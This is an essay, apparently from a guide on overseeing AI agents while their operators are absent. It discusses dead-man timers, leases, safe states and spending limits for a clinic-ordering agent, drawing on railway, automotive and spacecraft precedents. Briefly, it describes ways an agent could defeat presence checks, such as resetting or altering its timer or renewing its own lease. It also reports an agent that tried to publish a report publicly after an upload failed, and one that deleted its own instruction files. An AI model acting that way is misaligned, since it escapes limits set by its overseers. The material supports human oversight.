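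If the clinics' ordering agent reaches its limit of blocked actions on the first day of the operator's two-week holiday, orders stop and stock begins to run out, whether the agent shuts down or waits for an answer. The check may have prevented a bad order, but it has also created a problem only a person can solve. The message has to reach the deputy, who must know enough about the clinics' purchasing to tell a dangerous order from a false alarm.

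Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is realistic if such changes are rare. An automated check can take over hundreds of small approvals and leave a person with a few decisions a week, each with enough context to be worth reading. Those decisions should not go to someone who has already approved 50 requests that morning.

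## Detecting that the operator has gone

When an automated check stops an agent to ask a question, somebody has to be there to answer it, so an absence plan needs a way to detect when nobody is. The usual mechanism is a dead-man switch, which changes what a system does when an expected sign of human presence fails to arrive. Railways have used dead-man switches for decades because a train does not stop by itself when its driver collapses, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how the switches fail.

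### Three railway devices

The simplest device is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. If the driver lets go, the device cuts the train's power and applies the brakes.

A vigilance device requires a train driver to respond at regular intervals. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs et al., 1983) describes the German version. The driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly at least once every 35 seconds. Otherwise, a lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the emergency brakes come on at 35. The brakes also come on if the driver releases the pedal for more than 5 seconds, so the train will stop whether the pedal is weighted down or left unattended. The freight operator Rail Cargo Group describes a similar 30-second routine for its drivers today.

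American locomotives often have an alerter, which treats ordinary driving as a sign that the engineer (train driver) is present. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that control actions such as sounding the horn restart its timer. When no such action is needed, the engineer can restart it by pressing a button. If the timer runs out, an alarm sounds, and if the engineer still does nothing, the train brakes. A busy engineer may hardly notice the alerter, so it is much less of a nuisance than the German pedal.

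| Device | What it measures | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal or handle held in position | A steady force | The weight of a collapsed driver's legs, or a stick wedged under the desk |
| Response at regular intervals | A familiar movement, made on time | A drowsy driver's habit |
| Timer restarted by driving actions | The use of a control | A reflex, or an automatic system that works the same control |

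### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station in New South Wales, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's safety investigation report, *Waterfall*, concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station. The train kept accelerating at full power and reached the curve at about 117 km/h, nearly twice the 60 km/h limit. A separate public inquiry found that the driver had had a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

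The train had a dead-man system. The driver could either keep a handle twisted or hold a pedal in a middle position, and pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly would trigger the brakes. Investigators had three police officers of the driver's height and weight, about 118 kg, act unconscious in a simulator. The weight of their legs held the pedal in the middle position, and in one posture a single foot was enough. Measurements on six trains help to explain this. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg bag.

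The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman". The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. Letters, studies and risk assessments followed, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the device safer.

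Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight, somebody had applied a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and nothing suggested that the driver who died had ever used a stick.

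The dead-man system's parts passed their tests after the crash. They had presumably passed before it too, since the routine inspection every 90 days consisted of pressing the pedal with a foot until a lamp lit. The pedal was meant to detect an unconscious driver, but this inspection could not show whether such a driver would release it.

The railway's other safeguard was the guard, who rode at the back and could apply the emergency brakes. The guard had not been trained to recognise a speeding train. Some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and drivers expected a guard to call them before braking. Speeding was also common on that stretch, where 77 of 209 trains in the preceding week had averaged more than the limits allowed. The guard, who was probably very tired, realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake in the usual place, which was too late. A deputy called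 about an agent they barely know is in a similar position.

The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 70 seconds before the train overturned. An expert report for the inquiry concluded that the vigilance device already fitted to some other trains in the state would have slowed this one in time. The investigators still did not regard vigilance devices as a complete substitute, because on other track a train might become unsafe before even the shortest cycle ended. Any such timer has to run out before serious harm can occur.

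### Answering by habit

Much of the evidence that people can satisfy a vigilance device without paying attention comes from one German research group. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 train drivers, who said that operating the device's pedal became "second nature" within months. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes or begun to snore and still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Most drivers released it every 10 to 20 seconds, in a rhythm of their own, so the warning lamp seldom lit. Emergency braking was rare and happened mostly during slow driving and shunting, when the driver was busy. Likewise, an agent's operator may miss check-ins mostly during busy weeks.

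The researchers then put volunteers in a dark, silent chamber with nothing to do except operate the pedal, and recorded their brain activity. One participant spent long periods at very low alertness, down to light sleep, but kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. Brain activity rose shortly before a release and fell again afterwards, so the participants were waking just enough to operate the pedal and then dozing off again.

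These are sample recordings, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A dark chamber is also more likely to make people sleepy than a locomotive is. But the group found something similar on the road, where even untrained people operated a simulated device correctly while their driving got markedly worse. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) had already reported in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* that working train drivers developed a rhythm that got them through periods of low vigilance.

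More recent studies are small, and their results differ. Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, had 14 professional drivers use a simulator before and after a tiring 55-minute mental task. The drivers missed more of the device's reminders afterwards. The effect was large, but with so few drivers it could easily be chance (p = 0.25). If the effect is real, a missed response gives some information about the driver's state. Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, found no engineers who became less responsive to repeated alerts in a short series of pilot studies. Responsiveness is slightly different from attention, since an engineer can respond promptly to every alert without thinking about any of them.

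An engineer's reflex may have contributed to a fatal collision near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, in which a freight train ran past a stop signal and three crew members died. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the alerter should have activated about a minute after the engineer last moved the throttle. The train did not brake, so the engineer had presumably reset the alerter. The NTSB suggested that the alerter's flickering warning light, which a sleeper can perceive through closed eyelids, had prompted the engineer to touch a familiar switch without fully waking. No recording shows what the engineer did, so this is an inference.

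The NTSB asked for research into an alerter that would require thought to reset. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared an ordinary alerter with one that set a simple mental task. Only four students took part in this first phase of the research, too few to settle much. Even an ordinary alerter is probably better than none. After a 1997 collision in Kansas, the NTSB concluded that an alerter might have helped the engineer stay awake.

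### When a machine answers for the operator

At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a Union Pacific freight train ran past a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and hit another train head-on, killing its own engineer and conductor. Nearly five minutes earlier, the engineer had switched on a horn sequencer, which automatically repeats the horn pattern required at road crossings, and it ran for just over four minutes. The Federal Railroad Administration tested another locomotive of the same series and found that every automatic blast restarted the alerter's timer. The NTSB's acting chairman said the alerters had registered automatic signals as a person's actions, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016).

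It is uncertain whether a working alerter would have prevented the collision. The engineer may also have been resetting it by hand, and only 44 seconds passed between the end of the horn sequence and the impact, less than the alerter's 53-second cycle at that speed. But there were two earlier intervals in which it could have sounded and then applied the brakes. In *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, the NTSB listed the horn sequencer among the contributing factors. US rules now allow only a direct action by the engineer to restart the alerter's timer.

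An agent can easily defeat an operator's dead-man switch the way the horn sequencer defeated the alerter. If the agent works through the operator's account and any activity on that account restarts the timer, the timer will never run out while the agent is working. A heartbeat from the agent, like any other signal it sends, has the same flaw. It can show that the agent is running, but it can't prove that the operator is still there.

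The timer should ignore any proposed sign of the operator's presence that would still appear if the operator left and the agent kept running.

### Choosing a sign of presence

Signs that cost the operator nothing tend to prove little.

| Sign | Effort | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The personnel record lists the operator as employed | None | Nobody has recorded a departure | The operator may be ill or on leave, or the record may be late |
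| Somebody logs in to the operator's account | None beyond normal work | Somebody or something has the login | The agent may use the same account |
| Somebody clicks "I'm here" | A few seconds | Somebody or something received the message and responded | People click by habit, and a program can click too |
| Somebody correctly answers a question about the agent's recent work | A minute or two | Somebody has probably looked at the work | A lucky guess, or a program that reads the same records |

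The personnel record is good evidence that an operator has left, but the organisation should not rely on it to show that one is still present. If it records a resignation, the organisation should tell the deputy the same day, without waiting for any timer to expire. A sole trader has no personnel department and will need someone else, such as an accountant or a relative, to report the trader's death or long illness.

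Clicking to confirm one's presence is the office equivalent of pressing the German pedal. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and there is little reason to expect more thought from someone who repeatedly confirms their presence. The click does distinguish an operator at work from one in hospital, provided that no program can click for them.

A question about the agent's recent work comes closest to what the NTSB wanted, an alerter that requires thought. For the clinics' ordering agent, it might be "Which supplier received yesterday's largest order?", with four possible answers. An operator who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of getting one such question right and a 1 in 16 chance of getting two right. The correct answer should come from the suppliers' confirmations, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. The operator should answer on a device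 that the agent cannot use, or confirm the answer with a physical security key. A wrong answer should lead to a second question, not an immediate shutdown.

Another benefit of the question is that the operator has to look at the orders to answer it. It would be unreasonable to ask a train driver to do this every 30 seconds, but an agent's operator might need to do it only twice a week.

### Stop commands and leases

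In one arrangement, the operator regularly checks in with a monitoring program, a signal known as a heartbeat. If the check-ins stop, the program waits for a set time and then tells the agent to stop. This works only if the monitor is running, its message gets through, and the agent or its host obeys. If the network fails when the command is sent, or the monitor's server has been shut down because the departed operator stopped paying for it, no command arrives and the agent keeps running.

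A lease gives the agent permission to act until a stated time, and the permission ends then unless somebody renews it. The agent therefore stops by default, without anyone having to send a message. A lost message cannot keep it running past the end of the lease, although it can stop the agent too early.

Gray and Cheriton proposed the idea in *Leases* (1989) for a different problem. Computers on a network often keep local copies of files from a central server, and these go out of date when someone changes the original. The server therefore gives each computer a lease, say for 10 seconds, during which it can use its copy without checking with the server. A change to the original has to wait until every leaseholder approves it or, if the server cannot reach one of them, until that computer's lease expires. Once the lease has expired, the computer must check with the server before using its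 copy, even if the server could not notify it of the change.

They compared this with the later version of the Andrew file system, in which the server notified computers when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a computer, it let the change go ahead anyway, and the computer could keep using the old copy until it next tried to contact the server. The computer checked every ten minutes to limit the damage. An agent that misses its stop command is in the same position, except that it may have no reason to check.

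Leases depend on clocks, which can disagree. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder treat the lease as shorter than the server does. If the server grants a term of t_s, the holder can rely on it for

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here m_prop is the time the message takes to travel, m_proc is the time a computer needs to process a message at either end, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. Suppose an agent's lease lasts 120 hours, travel and processing take up to 2 minutes in total, and the clock allowance is 5 minutes. The agent should stop after 119 hours and 53 minutes.

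If the agent's clock runs fast or the server's runs slow, the agent stops sooner than it had to, which is harmless. A slow agent clock or a fast server clock is dangerous because the server treats the lease as over while the agent is still using it. A deputy who began ordering by hand at that moment could duplicate the agent's orders. When the two clocks show different times but drift by a known amount, the server can grant the lease as a length of time instead of an end time. An agent whose clock loses at most one second a day would then overrun a 120-hour lease by no more than 5 seconds.

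The original scheme assumes that computers may crash or lose messages but otherwise follow the rules. An agent that controls its own machine might not follow them, so it is safer for another party to enforce the end of the lease. The clinics could send all orders through a purchasing service that rejects the agent's credential after the end time. Enforcement would then depend only on the purchasing service's clock, not on the agent's clock or cooperation.

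The agent must also be unable to renew its own lease. Only a sign of presence from the operator or deputy should renew it. Gray and Cheriton note that a computer could request extensions before its leases ran out, but that an idle computer would then keep renewing leases on files nobody was using. An agent that renewed its own lease would likewise keep running indefinitely.

A fault in the lease renewal system stops a working agent even when its operator is present. Leases also prevent only new actions, so servers that an agent has already rented, as in the DN42 case, would keep running.

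Short leases limit how long an agent can overrun, but they need frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's system, renewal used only network traffic, and a term of 10 seconds was about right. Renewal by a person takes attention, so the term has to be in days. An organisation can combine short and long terms by having a control service renew the agent's credential every hour for as long as the operator's last correct answer is recent enough. If the operator resigns, an administrator tells the control service to stop renewing, and the agent loses its access within about an hour even if no message can reach it.

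### Keeping the timer out of the agent's reach

The timer should run outside the agent, on a separate account that the agent cannot change. The simplest reason is that restarting the agent can reset a timer inside it. If this happens every morning, the count never passes 24 hours, so it never reaches a 96-hour deadline. A timer inside a crashed or sleeping agent may not run at all.

An agent can also alter a timer it has access to, just as an agent that Shapira and colleagues tested deleted its own instruction files. It could do so without ill intent, since an agent told to keep the clinics supplied might treat an approaching deadline as another fault to fix.

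The account that runs the timer should not depend on the operator's login or payment card, because both may disappear on the day the operator leaves. If the timer fails, an agent running on a lease would at least stop, but one that stops only on command would keep running with no deadline.

A timer that stops an agent when check-ins fail also gives outsiders a way to stop it. They could do this without breaking into the agent, by flooding the operator's mailbox, getting the reminders classified as spam, or entering the wrong password until the system locks the operator out. A lease doesn't prevent this, because a blocked renewal looks the same as an absent operator. Making the check-in harder to forge can make the problem worse, since losing a security key would stop the agent just as an attack would.

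The deputy is the main defence, and should be able to renew the lease using a different account and a different channel, such as a phone call to a duty manager. If someone blocked the clinics' check-ins on a Friday evening, the deputy would get a call the following Tuesday and could renew the lease, so an attacker would have to block both people to stop the orders. The timer should also record failed attempts to check in, because ten rejected logins suggest a different problem from four days of silence.

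### Setting the clinics' timer

The clinics' operator works from Monday to Friday. The longest ordinary silence is a weekend followed by a Monday holiday, from Friday at 17:00 to Tuesday at 09:00, which is 88 hours. The clinics therefore call the deputy after 96 hours without a sign of presence, which gives the returning operator all of Tuesday to answer. If the deputy does not respond either, the agent goes on hold at 120 hours, on Wednesday at 17:00.

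A shorter timer would detect a real absence sooner but cause more false alarms. An ordinary weekend lasts 64 hours, so a 48-hour timer would alert the deputy every weekend unless the operator checked in from home. A 72-hour timer would do the same every long weekend. With the 96-hour timer, the operator needs to answer only twice a week, on Tuesday and Friday. At a minute each, these answers take less than two hours a year.

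But an operator who is present can forget and let the timer run out. If this happens in 5% of weeks, there will be 0.05 × 52 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If the deputy independently misses one call in ten, the agent will go on hold by mistake 0.26 times a year, or about once every four years.

The false alarms may matter more than the false holds. If the operator disappears without warning once every two years, the deputy will get about 3.1 calls a year, and 84% of them will be false. A deputy who has learned that the operator usually just forgot may stop responding quickly. The clinics could text the operator at 90 hours, just as the railway devices give a warning before they brake. If the text prompted a forgetful operator to answer four times out of five, false alarms would fall to about one every two years, and only half of the deputy's calls would be false.

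The estimate of 0.26 assumes that the deputy is no more likely to miss a call when the operator has missed a check-in. That assumption fails if the clinics' operator and deputy go on holiday in the same week, as they might if their children attend the same school. At Hoxie, the engineer and the conductor were both there partly so that one could catch the other's mistakes, but they fell asleep on the same trip. One of the reasons the NTSB gave was the early hour, which affected them both.

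Suppose one of the 2.6 false alarms each year falls in a shared holiday, when the deputy misses half of calls. False holds then rise to (1 × 0.5) + (1.6 × 0.1) = 0.66 a year. That is one every 18 months, two and a half times the first estimate. If the deputy were unreachable every time the operator missed a check-in, all 2.6 alarms would end in a hold.

Some shared absences are known in advance. Over a four-day Easter weekend, the operator is silent for 112 hours, from Thursday at 17:00 to Tuesday at 09:00, so the deputy would get a needless call on Monday evening. A five-day closure would mean 136 hours of silence, which would put the agent on hold before anyone returned. Lengthening the timer all year would prevent this but would also delay the response to a real absence. Naming a duty manager for each closure who can answer in the operator's place would be better.

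Ordinary weekends also cause a problem. If the operator answers on Tuesday at 10:00 and then falls ill, the deputy is called on Saturday at 10:00 and the hold begins on Sunday at 10:00. The deputy's entire 24 hours fall outside working time, when it is probably optimistic to assume that only one call in ten is missed. The clinics could pay the deputy to be on call at weekends, or they could move any weekend hold to Monday at 17:00. The second option is cheaper, but it lets the agent keep ordering for 151 hours after the operator's last answer, with only its spending cap to limit the damage.

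## Choosing what the agent does when nobody answers

When the clinics' timer runs out, the agent goes on hold, and somebody has to decide beforehand what "on hold" means. Engineers use the term safe state for the condition a system should enter when it can no longer rely on supervision. That state isn't always entirely safe. Stopping usually makes a train safe, but the clinics will eventually run out of gloves if their ordering agent stops.

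An agent has five broad options, shown here for the clinics.

| What the agent does | What this means for the clinics | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | It drops everything, even a half-placed order | Half-finished work, such as a payment with no delivery address |
| Finishes the current step and holds | It completes the order it has begun and places no more | Stock runs down |
| Continues with reversible actions only | It reads messages and drafts orders but pays for nothing | Somebody misjudged what can be reversed |
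| Continues as before | It keeps placing 8 orders a day | A fault lasts until a person looks |
| Passes control to someone else | The deputy orders by phone | The deputy may not answer, or may not know how |

An agent can combine these fallbacks. It might stop paying for things, keep reading its messages and send urgent questions to the deputy. Choosing a fallback for each kind of action is therefore better than choosing one for the whole agent.

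### How other fields have chosen

Regulators have written detailed rules for cars whose drivers stop responding. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long periods on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original rules, which took effect in January 2021 according to the UN treaty record, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

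The car has to keep checking that the driver could take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver immediately. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car demands that the driver take over, and it must make the demand more insistent within another 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least 10 seconds after the demand. If the driver is out of the seat for more than a second, the car must demand a takeover without waiting for the 15-second warning.

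These periods add up to about 55 seconds between the driver's last sign of attention and the start of the manoeuvre. A car at 130 km/h covers about 2 km in that time. It may slow down while it waits for the driver, but it generally must not stop, presumably because a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard.

During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h stops in about 9 seconds and 160 metres. It stops in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. It must not move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

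Some details of the regulation would suit agents well. If the car is due to reach a motorway exit soon, it must demand a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. Likewise, an agent whose key expires on Friday should ask for a person while there is still time to finish its work properly. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. Similarly, an agent that appears to be malfunctioning should not get the full day allowed to one that has only lost its operator.

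A similar problem arises when a drone loses the radio link to its pilot. Many consumer models wait a few seconds, climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off. Others hover or land, and the pilot can often choose the response before the flight. The right choice depends on the site. Landing on the spot is sensible over a field but not over a lake, and a drone that took off under a bridge may hit the bridge on its way back. A pilot who keeps last week's setting at a new site may therefore be relying on a response that is unsafe there.

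Trading venues offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a firm's outstanding offers to buy and sell if the firm's trading program loses its connection or stops sending regular signals for a set period, typically a few seconds. Without it, if prices moved while the firm was cut off, others could accept offers the firm would have withdrawn. Because the exchange cancels the offers itself, the service works even if the firm's computers have crashed. But the exchange does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that had bought one asset and was about to sell another to offset the risk is left holding the first.

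Spacecraft usually wait much longer, since they can go without commands for days in normal operation. Many have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries backup equipment in case its own radio has failed. In April 1978, Voyager 2 switched to its backup receiver after controllers had sent it no commands for a week. The backup was faulty, and the main receiver failed for good soon after the spacecraft switched back to it. The false alarm may not have caused either fault, but it shows the risk of relying on a backup that nobody has used lately, which for an agent could well be the deputy.

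| System | Trigger | Wait | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | Fewer than two signs of an available driver in 30 seconds | Up to 15 seconds of warning, then at least 10 seconds of demanding a takeover | Stop in the least risky place within reach |
| Consumer drone | Loss of the radio link | Typically a few seconds | Return, land or hover |
| Trading venue | Lost connection or missing signals | Typically seconds | Cancel outstanding orders |
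| Spacecraft | No valid command | Often days; a week on Voyager 2 in 1978 | Try backup radio equipment |

Spacecraft also have a more general response to serious faults, called safing. According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, the spacecraft ends its stored sequence of activities, turns off equipment it does not need and, with some exceptions, keeps its radio links in both directions. An agent on hold should likewise be able to receive instructions and report its condition. If an administrator cuts off all its access at once, the agent can do no harm, but the deputy may struggle to find out which orders it had already placed.

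Safing relies on somebody eventually sending a command. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* also includes a stored sequence that lets the spacecraft keep operating if it can no longer receive commands. Continuing makes sense in that case because the spacecraft would otherwise wait forever, and taking measurements harms nobody. Few agents with access to a payment card can continue as harmlessly.

### A satellite that kept transmitting

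Intelsat's communications satellite Galaxy 15 also kept operating after its controllers could no longer command it. It stopped responding on 5 April 2010, apparently because of a fault in the firmware that handled its commands and status reports, according to NextTV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. Its receiver and transmitter still worked, as The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) explains, so it kept broadcasting as it drifted east along an orbit it shared with other satellites.

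SatNews' *Galaxy 15 'Zombiesat' Gone Wrong* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to recover the Galaxy 15 satellite. The company then tried a stronger signal to make the satellite switch off its transponders, which receive and rebroadcast signals, but that also failed. In December, Galaxy 15 drifted past SES-1, a satellite that relayed data to the US National Weather Service. Interference briefly interrupted the data on 6 December, according to the Secure World Foundation (2011).

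The satellite recovered only because it ran out of power. Its solar panels no longer pointed at the sun, and on 23 December, 262 days after it stopped responding, its battery drained completely and its command unit reset. It then accepted commands again, and Intelsat put it in safe mode. Intelsat said the satellite had reset "as designed", according to *'Zombie' Satellite Comes Back to Life*.

That may be true, but the reset depended on the battery, which took most of a year to run down. If a separate timer had reset the command unit after two weeks without a valid command, Intelsat might have recovered the satellite in April. An agent that stops only when its prepaid credit runs out has much the same design. Galaxy 15 did little known harm, but it drifted for 262 days, and nobody had decided that this was an acceptable length of time.

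### What stopping costs

Galaxy 15 makes a good case for stopping. ClueBot NG, which finds and reverses vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, is an example of what happens when a useful program stops. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*.

While the bot was down, the time to reverse a bad edit almost doubled. People and other programs reversed a significantly smaller share of edits during the outage, but they eventually reversed the ones the bot would have caught. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that Wikipedia's other defences took over the bot's work, but did it far more slowly.

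The doubling probably understates the effect on the edits that the bot normally handled, because an average across all edits generally hides some of the delay. As an invented example, suppose that a bot reverses half of all vandalism almost instantly and people reverse the other half after ten minutes, for an average of five minutes. If the bot stops and people reverse everything after ten minutes, the average only doubles, but half of the vandalism now stays up for ten minutes instead of a few seconds.

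The study offers some reassurance about stopping an agent. Wikipedia lost a very active program without warning and the damage was temporary, though readers saw more vandalism in the meantime. But Wikipedia has many volunteers and other programs that look for vandalism anyway. Most organisations give a job to an agent to free people from it, and after a year there may be nobody left who does that job even occasionally. The harm from stopping an agent therefore depends heavily on who else is still doing the work.

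### A procedure for choosing

The following steps apply to each kind of action the agent takes.

1. Estimate how long the action can stop before somebody suffers serious or lasting harm, and how soon a person could take over. If the person would arrive first, the agent should stop the action.
2. If the harm would come first, ask whether somebody could undo the agent's mistakes if it carried on. If so, let the action continue within a cap.
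3. If neither harm can be undone, arrange for a person to take over before the operator leaves. If nobody is available, reduce the harm of stopping, for instance by building up stock, or do not give the agent the job.
4. Decide where the agent can pause without leaving something half done. It should stop at once only if the agent itself seems to be at fault or finishing the step would do more damage than abandoning it.
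5. Name the people who may restart it.

If the harm from pausing the agent and the harm from letting it continue can both be undone, the organisation should compare what it would take to put each right, and pause the agent if it is unsure. An operator who returns to a paused agent has to deal with a delay, but one who returns to an agent that has been making mistakes for two weeks has to find them before fixing them.

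Reversibility also has a time limit. A supplier may take back unopened boxes for 14 days, and a deleted file may stay in the backups for 30. If the operator is away for three weeks, an order placed in the first few days will be past its return date before anybody looks at it. An action is reversible only if a person will notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Sending an email almost never meets this test, though drafting one nearly always does.

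The clinics can compare their options using rough numbers. Suppose the ordering agent has a 1% chance each day of developing a fault that wastes the full $5,000 daily cap until somebody returns. Suppose also that each day without supplies costs the clinics $10,000 in cancelled appointments.

| Length of absence | Expected loss if the agent keeps ordering | Loss if it stops ordering |
|---|---|---|
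| 6 days | About $1,000 | $0 |
| 14 days | About $5,000 | $80,000 |

For a 6-day absence, the agent should stop, because the stock will last that long. For a 14-day absence, stopping would cost more than the $70,000 the agent could waste at worst. Patients' health matters more than either amount, which is another reason not to let the stock run out.

The numbers are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If a day without supplies cost only $1,000, stopping for 14 days would still lose $8,000, more than the expected loss from carrying on. The outcome depends mostly on whether somebody takes over before the stock runs out, so stopping the agent is a good choice only as part of a plan that gets a person there by then.

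### A fallback that needs someone to answer

Agent products often handle trouble by asking the user, as Claude Code does after its actions are repeatedly blocked. In one incident at Anthropic, with a user present, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

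The check can keep blocking bad actions when nobody is there, but a question needs a recipient, a deadline and a default action in case nobody answers in time. For example, the agent could send the question to the operator, call the deputy after two hours, and meanwhile do only work that does not depend on the answer. If neither had replied after a day, it would save its files and pause.

Sometimes no such arrangement is necessary. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses Claude Code's automated checks for research agents that work overnight and leave proposed code changes for engineers to review in the morning. If an agent got stuck at midnight, Nuro would probably lose a night's work and some computing time. Waiting for an answer is a good safe state if someone arrives every morning and nothing urgent depends on the result.

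The law does not yet offer much help with this choice, so for now organisations have to make it themselves. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the human oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without people. Many agents may also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and the duties for that category do not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028.

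### An agent that starts work when its user leaves

GenericAgent is an open-source agent program that researchers at Fudan University and a Shenzhen company described in 2026. In one session, it began choosing its own tasks after detecting that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. A policy set in advance allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, build tools and do reversible local maintenance, but not to make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes to the system.

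The agent worked through more than 15 rounds overnight. It checked which programs were using the network and found a stock-trading application occupying 939 ports at 3 a.m. It listed the programs that started automatically, including 267 scheduled tasks, and found two known security flaws in an installed software package. It wrote several small monitoring tools, read technology websites and corrected inconsistent names in its own history files.

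This is a sensible way to use the user's absence, and the list of exclusions is a good starting point for other agents. The agent spent most of its work inspecting things and recording what it found, so the user could ignore all of it without losing much. An inventory of scheduled tasks could even help someone find a forgotten agent.

The developers chose the session from more than 500 to show what the program could do, so it is weak evidence of how often such nights go well. Something outside the agent also needs to enforce the exclusions. GenericAgent can run any code it writes, and its developers say this ability could in principle replace all its other tools. Such an agent can break a written policy by mistake, for instance by running a cleanup script that deletes more than intended.

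Even permitted actions can cause trouble. A new monitoring tool is easy to delete, but only if the user knows it exists and has not come to rely on it. Websites can contain text intended to mislead an agent, and at night nobody is there to notice that its behaviour has changed. Thirty minutes is only as long as a lunch break, so the agent could start new projects several times a day. A user who is already behind on checking its work would return to find more to check.

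GenericAgent's failure procedure has the same gap as Claude Code's. The agent first tries a small correction, then a different approach or a search for missing information, and finally pauses to ask for help. In an overnight session, that last step is effectively a hold, which is fine for optional maintenance. For essential work, the operator would need to add a deputy.

The developers argue that an agent with very narrow permissions ends up "safe, but useless". That is a fair objection to restricting an agent tightly at all times. It is less persuasive when the restrictions apply only while the operators are away, because the organisation can give up some usefulness for a few days and restore it when somebody returns.

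### The clinics' plan

The clinics' agent does several kinds of work that need different treatment. When the hold begins, the agent finishes any order it has already started, checks that the supplier has confirmed it, and places no more. It keeps recording supplier messages, because doing so is harmless and the deputy will need them. It does not accept price changes, update payment details or agree to substitutes.

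A few messages cannot wait. If a supplier recalls a batch of syringes, the agent should forward the notice to the duty clinician immediately, even while it is on hold. It can send suppliers who ask about orders a fixed reply saying that ordering has paused and giving a phone number for the clinics. The reply should not mention that the operator is missing, because that would help a fraudster with a false invoice.

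Without new orders, the clinics' stock lasts 6 days. If deliveries take two working days, somebody has to place an order at least two working days before the stock runs out. If the operator was last heard from at 17:00 on a Friday, the plan might run as follows.

| Time | Who is told | What they are told or asked to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:00 | Operator | A text asks them to check in |
| Tuesday 17:00 | Deputy | A call asks them to renew the agent's lease or take over |
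| Wednesday 17:00 | Operator, deputy and clinic managers | Ordering has stopped, and stock will run out next Tuesday at 17:00 |
| Thursday 09:00 | The group's managing director | Nobody has taken over, so they must appoint someone that day |
| Friday 12:00 | Clinic managers | If there is still nobody in charge, order essential supplies by phone |

An order placed on Friday should arrive the following Tuesday, just before the stock runs out. That leaves less than two days from the start of the hold to find someone who can order. If that seems too tight, they could keep more stock or ask a supplier for a standing delivery of essentials that does not depend on the agent.

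Wednesday's message should list every order still on its way, so that the deputy does not order the same things again. It should also explain how to order by hand and ask one person to reply that they have taken over. If five people receive the message and nobody has to answer, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

The agent should not resume ordering just because the operator shows signs of being back. The operator or deputy should first read the recorded messages and check what people bought by phone, then deliberately restart the agent, just as the driver of a lane-keeping car must restart the engine. Otherwise, the agent might try to place every order it missed. After a 6-day hold, that would be 48 orders worth about $24,000, some of them for supplies already on the shelves. Once restarted, the agent should count the current stock and base its orders on that count.

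## Limiting what an unattended agent can spend and change

Under the clinics' plan, the ordering agent can keep working for 120 hours after the last sign of its operator. If it goes wrong on the first evening, the damage it can do depends on limits set beforehand.

A limit stops an agent even when nobody is watching, whereas an alert only notifies someone and leaves the agent running. Cloud companies use "budget" for both, so a planner should check what happens when spending reaches 100% of the budget. If the budget only triggers an email, it is an alert, and it does little good when the recipient can't respond.

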